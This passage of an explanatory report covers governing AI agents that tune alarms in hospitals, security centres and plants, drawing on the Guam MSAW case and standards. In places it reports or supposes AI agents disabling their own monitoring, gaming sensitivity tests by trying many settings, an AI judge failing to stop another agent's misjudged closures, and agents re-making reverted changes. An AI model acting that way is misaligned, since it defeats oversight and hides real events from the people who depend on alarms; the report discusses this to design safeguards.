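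Syed and Yasaei also put a statistical limit on the harm, which none of the security studies did. They set a maximum share of suppressed alarms that may be true, such as 5%, and accept a setting only if labelled alarms show with 95% confidence that the share stays below that maximum. If a single setting, fixed in advance, suppresses 300 alarms and none of them are true, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for that share. If researchers instead pick the best of 885 settings, that setting may have done well by chance, and correcting for this raises the upper limit to about 3.2%.

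Trying more settings can therefore leave a team unable to approve any of them. The strictest version of the test used one set of data to choose a setting and another to check it. Searching through 885 settings this way produced an approved one in only 1 of 15 runs. When the researchers also used the first set of data to shorten the list of candidates, 8 runs succeeded. They estimated that they would need about 4,000 labelled alarms to approve a setting in every run with all 885 candidates, but they had only 1,555.

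A hospital would need to remember that such a limit is a percentage of suppressed alarms, not of true ones. In the main set of repeated tests, the filter suppressed 2.4% of true alarms under the 5% limit. Doubling the limit to 10% raised that loss to 16%, because the filter suppressed so many more alarms overall.

The limit also applies to an average over all patients. About 6% of the alarms came without a usable pulse signal, which the filter would normally compare with the heart trace. Among the alarms it suppressed in that group, 7.5% were true, compared with 2.9% where all the signals were present. The overall result met the 5% limit, but these patients had less protection than the limit implies. A hospital could avoid this by never suppressing an alarm that lacks a pulse signal, which would add few alarms because so few lack one.

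## Deciding what an agent may change and who must approve it

An agent that wrongly changes a setting can hide every similar event until somebody notices, whereas wrongly closing an alert hides only one. Miss rates differ so widely between agent designs and models that a team can't assume its own agent's rate is low. The team should decide in advance which changes the agent may make, based on how much each could cause it to miss.

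Four levels of permission are enough for most teams:

- Act alone: the agent makes the change and the system logs it.
- Act with notice: the agent makes the change, and a named person receives a message at once and can undo it.
- Propose: the agent drafts the change, which takes effect only if a person approves it.
- Never: the agent can neither make the change nor draft it.

### Sorting changes by what they can lose

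Merging duplicate alarms removes the least information, because someone is still alerted to the fault. An agent may do this without approval, as long as each alarm still appears when it occurs by itself.

A longer delay misses short events and makes every other alarm late, but capping the delay limits both problems. Once staff have worked out the longest acceptable delay, the agent may adjust the delay up to that limit, as long as it gives notice. The limit has to cover the total delay between the sensor and the person. If a monitor waits 15 seconds and the paging system waits another 15, adding 10 seconds to each raises the total from 30 seconds to 50.

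Raising a threshold is harder to judge because the drop in false alarms is easy to see, but the extra missed warnings are not. An agent should therefore only propose a new threshold, not set it, and should include an estimate of how many more warnings would be missed.

Suppression can remove the strongest signals along with the weakest, as the undocumented change at Guam did. The agent should only propose suppression, and only for a narrow, temporary condition. For example, London Health Sciences Centre's *Managing Alarms/Alarm Safety*, guidance for staff at a Canadian hospital, advises turning off the monitor's breathing measurement for a patient on a ventilator, because the ventilator already measures breathing. The suppression then has to end when the patient comes off the ventilator.

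Changing who receives an alarm can delay the response without changing measured sensitivity, so the delay is easy to overlook. If an agent moves alerts from the on-call analyst to a queue that staff read at nine each morning, an alert about an attack at 6 p.m. goes unread for 15 hours. The agent may add a recipient if it gives notice, but it should only propose removing one.

An agent that triages alerts may close individual alerts on its own if a person has approved it to close that kind, and if people keep investigating a random sample of the alerts it closes. It may also restore an alarm's last approved setting on its own. It should give notice when it makes an alarm more sensitive than that, because the extra alerts could overwhelm staff.

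The table applies these levels to a hospital ward, a SOC and a chemical plant. The values are only examples, and people who know the patients, network or process would have to choose their own.

| Change | Agent may | Ward | SOC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Act alone | One page when two systems report the same low-oxygen episode | One case for 40 identical alerts about one laptop | One alarm for low flow and low pressure after a pump stops |
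| Lengthen a delay within a limit | Act with notice | One patient's alarm for oxygen of 85–89%: from 15 to at most 30 seconds | Repeated failed log-ins: from 2 to at most 10 minutes | High tank level: from 5 to at most 20 seconds |
| Raise a threshold | Propose | The ward's low-oxygen limit: from 90% to 88% | Failed log-ins before an alert: from 10 to 20 an hour | Pump bearing temperature: from 80°C to 85°C |
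| Suppress an alarm | Propose, with an end date or event | Monitor's breathing alarm, until the ventilator comes off | Alerts about the company's own network scanner, for 30 days | Low-level alarm on a tank emptied for cleaning, until filling starts |
| Remove a recipient | Propose | Loose-electrode alarms: from the nurse to a technician | Test-server alerts: from the on-call analyst to the morning queue | Pump vibration: from the operator to maintenance staff |
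| Tune down an exempt alarm | Never | Stopped heart, stopped breathing, lethal rhythms | Tampering with security logs or monitoring | Fire, gas leaks, last alarm before an emergency shutdown |

Approval requirements should depend on how many people a change affects as well as the kind of change. One approver may be enough for a single patient's oxygen alarm limit, because the approver can look at the patient. A new default for the whole ward also affects patients who have not arrived yet, so it needs two approvers and better evidence.

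### What an approver needs to see

*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* describes how a SOC might let an agent propose changes. The agent reads closed cases that analysts marked as false alarms, finds the rule that fired, and writes an exclusion. It submits the exclusion as a pull request, a proposed edit that people can review before it enters the live rules. Software checks that the rule is valid, tries it on sample events, and estimates its effect on the last 30 days of data. A detection engineer then reviews the technical change, and the head of the SOC reviews its effect on operations. High-risk changes also need a security architect's approval.

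The workflow's main example shows why each proposal needs a close reading. An analyst comments that a certain user is allowed to run a remote-access program, and asks for an exclusion wherever the computer's name is *not* the one given. Taken literally, this would silence the rule on every computer except that one. The agent instead excludes one program, run by one user, on that one computer, which is almost certainly what the analyst meant. Another agent might follow the comment literally and cite the same comment as its justification. Approvers should therefore see the original request beside the change, with a plain statement of which computers would stop raising alerts.

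Some of the other examples break the workflow's checklist, which warns against excluding entire subnets (blocks of network addresses). One exclusion covers development machines across a block of 65,536 addresses. Another drops alerts about a finance account between 2 and 4 a.m., when few people would be around to notice that someone had taken it over. Only one of the four exclusions has an expiry date.

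The suggested performance measures are the fall in false positives, the number of rules tuned each week, the share of tuning done automatically and how often staff reverse a change. None measures missed attacks. A sample dashboard shows 15 rules tuned in a week and a 72% fall in false positives, but an agent that was hiding attacks could produce the same figures. An approver also needs to know how many known real events a proposed change would have missed, which was the most serious, and what people found when they investigated a random sample of the alerts it would suppress.

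### Limits that hold when an approver makes a mistake

A minimum sensitivity stops an agent that was told only to cut alerts from cutting too many. Someone outside the alarm team sets the minimum, for example at 95%, and a separate program tests each change on stored real events and on seeded ones. If a change would take sensitivity below the minimum, the program rejects it, no matter who approved it.

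The agent should not see the test events, because it could then find settings that pass the test and fail elsewhere. The program should also cap the number of attempts and keep some unused events for a final test. A setting that really catches 93% of events has about a 1.4% chance of catching 59 out of 59 and so appearing to meet a 95% minimum. An agent that tried 100 such settings, each on a fresh set of 59 events, would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one accepted. With the same 59 events each time, the chance would probably be lower, since similar settings tend to pass or fail together, but it would be hard to calculate.

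Exempt alarms need protection because a vital alarm can also be the one that is most often false. An agent that ranked alarms by how often they were false would have put the stopped-heart alarm of the 54-year-old man with weak electrode signals near the top. For an exempt alarm, the agent may ask for a repair, such as having a nurse check the electrodes. If repairs don't help, people have to decide what to do.

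Automatic expiry deals with temporary settings that outlive their purpose, as the one at Guam did. On the expiry date, the old alarm comes back unless a person renews the change using recent evidence, and the agent can't renew its own changes. At the sample dashboard's pace of 15 a week, a SOC without expiry dates would have 780 changes in force after a year. With a 90-day limit, it would have about 190, and staff would review about 15 expiring changes a week. Spreading out the expiry dates and warning staff beforehand helps prevent dozens of alarms from returning on the same morning.

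Many changes should end when a particular event occurs, rather than on a set date. London Health Sciences Centre suggests that staff may adjust alarms temporarily while they treat a critical event, then readjust them once the patient is stable. A patient's individual limits should also end when the patient leaves the bed, so that the next patient starts on the ward's defaults, which Jacques and Williams describe as a safety net for new arrivals.

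Without a written reason, nobody can tell later whether a change still makes sense. London Health Sciences Centre tells staff to document why they disabled an alarm, because the monitor stores the setting but not the reason. A useful reason identifies the pattern of false alarms, the evidence for that pattern and the kind of real event the change might hide. A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any change, so approvers should read the cases cited and not rely on how well the reason is written.

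A second approver protects against one person's error or self-interest. If two people each catch 80% of bad changes and judge independently, only 4% get past both, but 20% get through if the second person signs whatever the first has signed. Each should therefore decide before seeing the other's answer. Another AI agent is a doubtful substitute for a human approver, especially if both agents run on the same model. In the ALERT-BENCH tests, the judging agent never stopped the investigating agent from closing a real attack alert.

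One of the approvers should be accountable for missed events. At London Health Sciences Centre, the bedside nurse is accountable for the monitor's alarms, and colleagues must never disable one without telling that nurse. The same rule would suit an agent, which would have to tell the accountable approver whenever it disabled an alarm.

None of these limits works if the agent can edit them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. Telling an agent to leave a setting alone is therefore weaker protection than giving it an account that cannot change the setting. That account should only be able to read the settings and add proposals to a queue. A separate service, with credentials the agent does not have, applies approved changes. For changes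 that need no approval, it first checks that each is within the agent's limits. The agent should have no write access to the minimum sensitivity, the list of exempt alarms, the expiry dates, the change log or its own permissions.

A team can easily leave a way around this by accident. The *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* lists a connection to the live security system that can "manage rules". An agent with full use of it could change a rule without a pull request, so a team copying the design should make that connection read-only. The agent should also be unable to edit labels that rules rely on. If a rule ignores machines labelled "development", anyone who can change a machine's label can silence its alerts.

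### Small losses that add up

Suppose an agent makes 20 changes in a year, and each loses 1% of the real events that the alarm was still catching. Any one of them looks harmless, but together they leave:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

An alarm that began the year with 99% sensitivity would end it at 81%, about the same as the 0.1% setting in the example of 10,000 intervals. With 10 real events a week, an alarm at 81% would miss about 94 more events a year than one at 99%. The loss would be smaller if several of the changes made the alarm miss the same events.

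A reviewer who compares each change only with the previous setting will never see this cumulative loss. The reviewer should instead compare each new setting with a fixed baseline, such as the settings in force when the team last tested the alarm thoroughly. If the team allows a total loss of 3% from the baseline, three changes that each lose 1% fit within the limit (0.99³ ≈ 97%). A fourth would exceed it unless the team reversed an earlier one.

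A change that loses 1% of real events is hard to detect on its own. In the example, 30 days of data contain about 43 real events. Even if the team knew of all 43, there would be a 65% chance that the change lost none of them. All 20 changes together would lose about eight, which would be hard to overlook. The team should therefore replay its accumulated changes together, as well as testing each one.

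Capping the number of changes between full tests also helps, because a change that passes a test on 59 events without a miss could still lose nearly 5% of real ones. In the worst case, twenty such changes would leave only 36% of the original sensitivity. A rule such as "no more than ten changes or 90 days between full tests" would prevent this with little extra work.

A limit on the overall loss of sensitivity can still allow an agent to suppress every alert about one rare kind of event. If a certain type of attack makes up 1% of the total, suppressing every alert about it reduces overall sensitivity by just 1%, so serious kinds of event need their own limits.

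### What current rules require

Current standards and laws mostly require an organisation to control changes to its alarms or its AI systems, but let the organisation decide how. None of those described here has a rule specifically for AI agents that tune alarms.

The main American standard for process plants is ISA-18.2. Its current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), although ISA was starting work on a revision in late 2022. The international standard, IEC 62682, is based on ISA-18.2, and its current edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). It requires plants to document changes to alarms, record when operators shelve them, and routinely monitor for unauthorised suppression. It also has separate provisions for shelving, testing and taking out of service "highly managed" alarms, which a plant controls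 more strictly than others. These alarms are natural candidates for the list that an agent may never tune down.

Another clause covers "programmatic changes", in which software alters an alarm's settings, so a plant would find it hard to argue that an agent's changes fall outside the standard. But IEC gives only some requirements and recommendations for a change-management procedure, not the procedure itself, so each plant has to decide who approves which changes.

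The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, goes further on authority. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, require a hospital to identify the alarms that matter most and write policies for managing them. The policies must cover when staff may disable an alarm or change its limits, and who has the authority to set the limits, change them or turn them off. They must also cover checking that each alarm has accurate settings, works properly and is detectable. Such a policy should prevent confusion like that at Massachusetts General over whether anyone could switch off the crisis alarm. But each hospital decides what its policy says, so a weak policy could meet the requirement.

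These duties are older than the document. The Joint Commission (2025) described the January 2026 revisions as substantial but free of new concepts. Jacques and Williams discussed the Commission's goal on alarm safety in 2016. The alarm requirements cover who "in the organization" holds each kind of authority and do not mention software. A hospital that lets an agent adjust limits should name the person whose authority the agent is using, since that person will have to explain the change if something goes wrong.

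The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve changes to a device in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers this process for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they will have. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the initial guidance to 4 December 2024 and the final version to 18 August 2025.

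The guidance is a set of recommendations for manufacturers, so it applies to a company updating its alarm filter but not to a ward choosing an oxygen limit. The principle would work on a ward too. People would approve a range of changes and the test each must pass, and the agent could then act quickly within that range.

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule on human oversight, but the rule does not apply yet. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and can override or stop them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, on 27 July, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates:

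| Kind of high-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Certain uses in critical infrastructure fall under the earlier date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An alarm filter built into a medical device would usually fall under the later one. For machinery, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

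Whether an agent that tunes alarms counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording, which excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can silence a gas alarm at a waterworks therefore seems to be a safety component, even if its vendor markets it as an efficiency tool. An agent in an ordinary SOC probably is not, because the original Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. Many chemical plants may also fall outside the list of critical infrastructure, which covers road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

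According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without extra obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Replacing the language model behind an agent could well count as a significant change, though regulators or courts would have to settle that.

A provider may also decide that its system has a listed use but poses no significant risk. It must document that assessment before selling the system, and the European Union's amending regulation envisages that national authorities can request it. A hospital or plant considering such a product should ask for the assessment too.

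### When approval becomes a formality or takes too long

People who approve a steady stream of sensible proposals tend to stop reading them. If one proposal in 50 is bad, someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time and has no obvious reason to change. Agents make this worse because they can easily produce 150 proposals a week. At 10 minutes each, reviewing 15 proposals takes two and a half hours, but reviewing 150 takes 25 hours, so the approver will sign most of them without reviewing them.

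This objection is strong enough that no scheme should depend on approval alone. The minimum sensitivity, the exempt list, the expiry dates and the cumulative limit still work even if the approver stops paying attention. A cap on open proposals also helps, because the agent then has to choose the few changes that would remove the most noise.

A team can measure how carefully its approvers read by adding flawed proposals to the queue, such as an exclusion that covers a whole network when the stated reason concerns one computer. The service that applies changes must block these test proposals even if someone approves them. If an approver lets through 10 out of 20, approval stops only about half of such mistakes, and the team can send fewer proposals for review or assign a different reviewer. Approving should take at least as many clicks as rejecting.

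The opposite complaint is that approval takes too long, which harms patients or customers. Jacques and Williams report that many hospitals forbid staff to change a patient's alarm limits without a doctor's order or the agreement of two nurses. Adjusting the limits for one patient can then take a lot of coordination, and sometimes a committee discussion, so the patient may have gone home before the change is approved.

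A ward can estimate the harm from waiting. Suppose that moving from a 5% to a 1% false-alarm rate would lead staff to act on 90% of alarms instead of 80%. The share of real events that get help would rise from 79% to about 86%. With 10 events a week, a six-week wait for a committee would mean that about four more events went without help, and staff would hear some 2,400 extra false alarms. If the response did not improve at all, the wait would do no harm to patients, so the estimate depends heavily on how much the response improves, which the ward would have to measure.

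Most of the wait for approval is avoidable. The agent can make repairs and merge duplicate alarms without approval, and it can shorten or lengthen an alarm delay within minutes if the new setting is in a range approved in advance. It can propose changes to one patient's limits to the bedside nurse, if hospital policy lets the nurse accept them for the rest of the shift. Only changes to the ward's defaults then need to go to the committee.

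For those larger changes, the team can start shadow running on the day the agent makes the proposal. The approvers then have several weeks of results when they meet, which they would have needed anyway. Each proposal should have a deadline. If nobody has decided by then, the proposal should go to a more senior person and should never take effect by default.

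## Checking and reversing changes after they take effect

A change can pass every test and still hide real events once it is live, because the tests used old data and the ward, network or plant may have changed since. The team therefore has to keep checking. A quiet alarm and a lack of complaints are very weak evidence that the change is safe, though they are the easiest evidence to collect.

### How little a silent alarm shows

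If real alarms come independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of hearing none for a time *t* is:

P(silence) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

Here *m* is the average time between alarms. An alarm that should sound once a month on average will stay silent for three months about 5% of the time (e⁻³), even if it works perfectly. If it should sound once every ten years on average, the chance of silence falls to the same 5% only after 30 years.

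Silence can never show that an alarm works, because a disabled alarm is always silent. It can only raise suspicion that the alarm is disabled, and only slightly if the alarm covers rare events. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a change has disabled an alarm. If a working alarm would sound once a month on average, three silent months raise that chance to about 69%. If it would sound once in ten years on average, three silent months raise the chance to only 10.2%.

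Partial losses are harder to notice. An alarm that should sound 12 times a year on average will sound six times or fewer in about 5% of years, so a count of six or fewer is a reasonable warning sign. But an alarm that misses half the real events will still sound more than six times in about 40% of years.

False alarms are better than real ones for checking that an alarm still works, because there are more of them. Guam's restored low-altitude warning gave about 18 a day, and at that rate a four-hour period would be silent by chance only 5% of the time. Alerts bunch together when flights do, so four hours of silence is too short to indicate a fault, but a silent day would be very suspicious. This check only helps if somebody expects to hear the alarm, and the staff on Guam took silence to mean that the change had worked. A team that removes nearly all of an alarm's false alarms also loses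 this way of checking it.

Alarms for rare events therefore need regular tests that use deliberately introduced test events and check every step from the sensor to the person who receives the alarm. Suppose a hidden fault or bad change disables an alarm once every two years on average, and the alarm stays disabled until the next test. It will be out of action about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% with monthly tests.

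### What the FAA found when it checked its other sites

Technicians regularly tested Guam's minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) while it was blocked. The NTSB's *FAA's Response to Questions Regarding MSAW at Guam CERAP & Tower* (1997) describes a weekly and a monthly test (the CERAP is the island's radar centre). Each week, technicians set a value in the computer that made the horn sound, which tested the horn but not whether a low aircraft would set it off. The monthly test was better designed because it called for a simulated aircraft low enough to trigger an alert. With the warning blocked, a simulated aircraft near the runway should have produced no alert, so the test should have failed. Both tests were still logged as complete, and the FAA's answers do not explain how. Technicians may have placed the simulated aircraft in the one-mile outer ring where the warning still worked.

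An audit had not fixed the problem either. In 1995, the FAA completed a review of the warning's settings at 190 facilities, including Guam.

After the crash, the FAA recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it. According to the FAA's chronology, which the NTSB published, the agency found one problem, at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a newly installed radar. The FAA also flew its own aircraft at 23 sites to check whether the warning responded. The flights at Florence, South Carolina, revealed an area where the warning was blocked without the agency's knowledge. Flight International reported that the faults at Fayetteville and Florence had caused no known incidents, so nobody had noticed them.

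Two of the 23 sites failed their flight checks, according to the NTSB's *Executive Summary and Fact Finding Review of National MSAW Program* (1997). That is about 9%, compared with the 0.5% of sites where recertification found a problem. The FAA may have chosen the 23 sites because it doubted them, and two failures are too few for a precise estimate. But the difference is large enough to suggest that flying an aircraft through the protected area found faults that ground checks had missed.

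The same review found a worse error at Dallas–Fort Worth, which had apparently passed recertification a few weeks earlier. The manual was unclear, so staff had entered the alert altitudes for landing aircraft as heights above the ground, while the software read them as heights above sea level. Every altitude was 600 feet too low, so a warning meant to sound 400 feet above the ground would have been set 200 feet below it. Staff in Chicago had made the same mistake, and the altitudes there were as much as 800 feet too low. Staff in New York had too, but the airport there is almost at sea level, so the error made little difference. An auditor comparing the settings with the site's own paperwork would have missed the error, because the two matched.

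Technicians at the ten facilities in the review said they tested the alarm every day with a diagnostic program that sounded the horn. Some said they would run this test even if the warning was blocked, because the program did not use the live software. Dunham noted in *NTSB Staff Review and Conclusions* that technicians were comfortable checking horns, lights and displays, but regarded the software as the air traffic staff's concern. Controllers generally did not know where the warning was blocked or who could approve blocking it. Each group could do its job properly without anyone checking that a low aircraft would set off an alert.

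Until September 1997, the FAA did not require inspections of new radars to cover the warning, either on the ground or in flight. It then added that requirement, introduced periodic checks and made the warning part of its regular facility evaluations. In November, it gave one office sole authority over the settings. The NTSB's *FAA's Review and Corrective Actions Concerning National MSAW Program* describes that office's method for the type of system used at Guam. A specialist spent about two days checking each site's safety settings line by line, corrected the program, then extracted the settings again and repeated the process until there were no errors. The office also wrote a test scenario for each site for local staff to check that the warning worked. By late January 1998, it had finished 38 of 130 sites, which covered 178 airports.

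Even so, errors remained. In January 1998, a Learjet crashed while approaching Houston, killing both pilots. Investigators found that the warning altitude for its runway was 100 feet above the ground instead of 402, which is good evidence that a national recertification could miss a wrong setting. The case is only weak evidence that the setting contributed to the deaths, because the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) gives the probable cause as the crew's continued descent without seeing the runway and does not list the warning setting among the contributing factors.

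Restoring warnings also brought back nuisance alarms. Nearly everyone interviewed at the ten facilities reported that they were chronic, and one person said, "Visitors hear the alarm more than we do." Palm Springs still blocked part of its coverage on clear days. The FAA sent help to reduce the alarms there and at Aspen, Colorado.

### A register of active suppressions

The FAA had no central list that would have shown the blocked areas at Guam and Florence. A suppression register is such a list. For each suppression in force, it gives the owner, the reason, the previous setting, the expiry date or event, and the number of alarms hidden recently. The entries might look like this:

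| Suppressed alarm | Owner | Ends | Hidden in the past 30 days (previous 30) | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about the company's network scanner | Security engineer | In 12 days | 1,240 (1,180) | Nothing until it expires |
| Failed log-ins on one file server | Security engineer | In 40 days | 310 (22) | Investigate the hidden alerts today |
| Low level in a tank emptied for cleaning | Shift supervisor | When filling starts | 1 (0) | Confirm that the tank is still empty |
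| Monitor's breathing alarm, bed 12 | Bedside nurse | When the ventilator comes off | 0 (16) | Check whether the patient has left |

The counts of hidden alarms are the most useful part, because a sudden rise may mean that a real event is among the harmless ones. The system can only provide these counts if it still records the alarms it hides. *Principles for alarm systems design* distinguishes suppression, which keeps an alarm off the main displays but leaves it available in more detailed ones, from filtering, which leaves operators no way to see it. Teams should avoid filtering where they can.

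The register should come from the live system, since a list compiled from approval forms would omit any unapproved changes. Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014) recommends periodically comparing a plant's running settings with a master database. This would reveal, for example, that someone had moved a limit from 10.0 to 99.99. The comparison can't detect a bad setting that is also in the master database, so someone still has to check whether each entry makes sense. Guam's 1996 software, for example, kept the 54-mile setting, and a master database built from it would have matched the live system.

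American law already requires something similar for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. Under eCFR's *Control room management*, operators must check at least once a month for safety-related points with inhibited alarms, false alarms, or manually entered values that have lasted longer than the maintenance work requires. If an operator enters a normal pressure while a sensor is under repair and forgets to remove it, the alarm stays on but cannot sound. Operators must also verify alarm limits at least once a year and whenever they calibrate or change the instrument. A similar rule for radars might have caught the error at Fayetteville.

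People sometimes suppress alarms physically, in ways software can't list, so someone has to walk round, check volume controls, speakers and pagers, and look for unplugged monitors. After a light aircraft crashed near Washington in 1996, an investigator found that the radar room's only speaker for low-altitude warnings was covered with heavy paper and tape.

### Finding misses and the settings that hid them

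As with replays, the team should keep collecting real events that people discovered by means other than the alarm, and check whether the alarm sounded for each. A hospital can use emergency calls, deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care. A security team can use reports from employees, banks and the police, and a plant can use maintenance records and operators' logs.

*Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) shows how much an alarm log can leave out. Lacker searched Pennsylvania's patient-safety reports from June 2004 to December 2010 for deaths connected with monitoring, and found 35 related to how staff or equipment handled alarms. In 14, the monitor was not connected to the patient. In six more, the patient was away for tests or between monitors. The logs would usually contain no alarm for these patients, so anyone reading only the logs would see no sign of a problem. In one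 case, a nurse answered an alarm from an infusion pump and found the patient without a pulse and the heart monitor's leads disconnected. The reports can't show how common such deaths are, because they include only what staff recognised and wrote down.

These outside sources also give a rough estimate of sensitivity. If they reveal 20 real events and the alarm sounded for 15 of them, the alarm's sensitivity is about 75%, though with so few events it could be from about 50% to 90%. The estimate will be wrong if those events were unusually easy or hard to detect, but if the alarm had sounded for 19 out of 20 before a change, the drop would still be a strong reason to investigate.

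Each missed warning needs a review that traces the signal from the sensor to the person and identifies the setting that stopped it. That setting may be obscure. In one of Lacker's cases, a manufacturer's default saved battery power by switching off a portable heart monitor after ten minutes without a usable signal. Guam's controllers used another system in which the alarm sound could be set to last from 0 to 86,400 seconds. At zero, the warning appeared on the screen without a sound.

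Reviewers often test a suspect setting by restoring it and replaying the event. This test can miss the cause if two changes are each enough to hide the event. Suppose a threshold is too high and a suppression covers the same machine. Restoring either one alone still produces no alarm, so neither appears to be the cause. A better test starts from the old settings, under which the alarm sounds, and adds the changes one at a time until it no longer does. The reviewer should then undo that change and test the remaining ones, in case another would also have hidden the event.

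The review of a missed warning should also go back to the last full test that the alarm passed, even if that was years ago. The *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* suggests searching the past 30 days of rule changes for the word "tune". That would miss changes described in other words and older changes, such as Guam's setting, which had been in force for 30 months. A miss that harmed nobody should get the same review, because luck may have been all that prevented harm.

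### When and how to restore the old setting

Before a new alarm setting goes live, the team should decide what would make it restore the old one. Afterwards, people who like having fewer alarms will find reasons to delay restoring it.

A single miss is not always a good trigger for reversing a change. In the example of 10,000 intervals a week, moving from a 5% to a 1% false-alarm rate was expected to add 0.4 misses a week, or 1.6 every four weeks. If that estimate is right, five or more extra misses would occur in four weeks only about 2% of the time. A team that learns of just a quarter of its misses should expect to find 0.4 extra misses in four weeks, so three would be enough to trigger a reversal. The threshold should be low here because the two settings were expected to do about equal harm if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so any lasting excess of misses over the estimate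 makes the new setting worse.

The number of alarms also needs an expected range. The 1% setting should produce about 110 alarms a week, real and false, and with random variation the count would usually fall between 90 and 130. A drop to 60 needs the same investigation as a rise to 160, even if people welcome it. Real alarms often cluster, so a team should base the range on its own past weeks where it can.

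| What the team finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A miss of a kind that approvers said the change could not hide | Restores the old setting at once |
| A seeded event that the change stopped from reaching anyone | Restores the old setting at once |
| More misses, or more real events among sampled suppressed alerts, than approvers accepted | Restores the old setting, then estimates the loss again |
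| An alarm count outside the expected range | Investigates within a day and restores the old setting if it finds no cause |
| A new sensor, software version or AI model | Repeats the full test and restores the last approved setup if the test fails |

Too many statistical triggers would keep changing the settings. If a team watches ten independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false signal each month, at least one will give a false signal in about 40% of months. An unusual count should therefore start an investigation, while a failed end-to-end test alone should be enough to restore the old setting.

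Reversing a change can be harder than expected. The FAA took 17 days to restore the warning at Guam, partly because it first adjusted the settings to reduce the nuisance alarms. A team should rehearse the reversal on a copy of the system, time it, and make sure that someone on every shift has the authority and the password to do it. It should also warn staff that returning from the 1% to the 5% setting would raise alarms from about 110 to 510 a week, because people who are not ready for the increase may silence the alarms.

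Alerts hidden by the change stay hidden even after the setting is restored. If the change was live for six weeks, it suppressed about 2,400 alerts, of which two or three were probably real. A security team should review the suppressed alerts, starting with the highest scores, because an intruder who got in during that time may still be there.

The team then has to test the restored alarm with a seeded event. On Guam, for example, the FAA told investigators in September 1999 that the control tower was now receiving audible low-altitude warnings, but about two weeks later it confirmed that the tower was not. The equipment was in place, but the warning would sound in the tower only if the radar centre transferred responsibility for the aircraft's data to it, which the centre did not do. That October, the FAA reconfigured the system so that the alarm would sound in both the tower and the radar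 centre.

### When an agent makes many changes a day

If an AI agent makes 40 changes a day and the team discovers a missed warning 90 days later, any of 3,600 changes could have caused it. The team needs records to trace the missed warning back to the change responsible.

The current settings may be no help in explaining an event earlier the same day. Suppose an agent may adjust the delay on one patient's oxygen alarm between 15 and 30 seconds, and the log contains these entries:

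| Time | Entry | Delay in force |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Full copy of all settings | 15 seconds |
| 09:12 | Agent lengthens the delay | 20 seconds |
| 15:05 | Agent lengthens the delay | 30 seconds |
| 16:30 | Agent shortens the delay | 15 seconds |

At 15:20, the patient's oxygen falls to 86% for 24 seconds and no alarm sounds. A reviewer who looks at the monitor at 17:00 will see a 15-second delay and conclude that the monitor is faulty. To find the delay that was set at 15:20, the reviewer takes the last full copy of the settings from before the event and applies each logged change in order up to that time. The result is 30 seconds, so the drop ended before the alarm was due to sound.

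The log must record both when the agent sent each change and when it took effect on the device. If the monitor had lost its connection and received the 15:05 change only at 15:25, the delay at 15:20 was still 20 seconds. The alarm should then have sounded, so the change did not cause the missed alarm. The devices' clocks also have to agree. Siemens recommends recording the time, the old and new values and who made each change. For an agent, the log should also include the model version, its instructions and the reason for the change. Nobody should be able to edit past entries. Every night, the system should make a new full copy of the settings and compare it with those reconstructed from the log to find any unrecorded changes.

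With such a log, a reviewer can find the change that stopped the alarm from sounding in 12 replays, instead of testing 3,600 changes individually. The reviewer first replays the missed event under the settings in force halfway through the 90 days. If the alarm sounds, the change came later; otherwise, it came earlier. Repeating this step halves the number of candidates each time. The method assumes that the alarm stopped only once. If the agent has switched a setting back and forth, the reviewer may have to start from the day of the miss and work backwards.

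Reviewers cannot tell from an agent's settings alone why it closed an alert, because the same model may reach a different verdict when it runs again and the records it searched may have changed. The system therefore needs to save the agent's searches, the evidence it read and its verdict. If the agent learns from past cases, restoring its settings leaves the wrong closures in its case history. Someone has to correct those closures or mark them as unknown.

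Releasing changes to shared settings once a day, as a single batch, lets the team run its seeded events on the whole batch and undo all of it if any event fails. Urgent changes that make an alarm more sensitive don't have to wait for the batch, and neither do adjustments for one patient within approved limits.

Restoring an old setting also brings back the false alarms that led the agent to change it. The agent will probably try to make the same change again, perhaps within hours and with a slightly different description. The service that applies changes should therefore block the agent from tuning down that alarm until a person has finished reviewing the missed warning.
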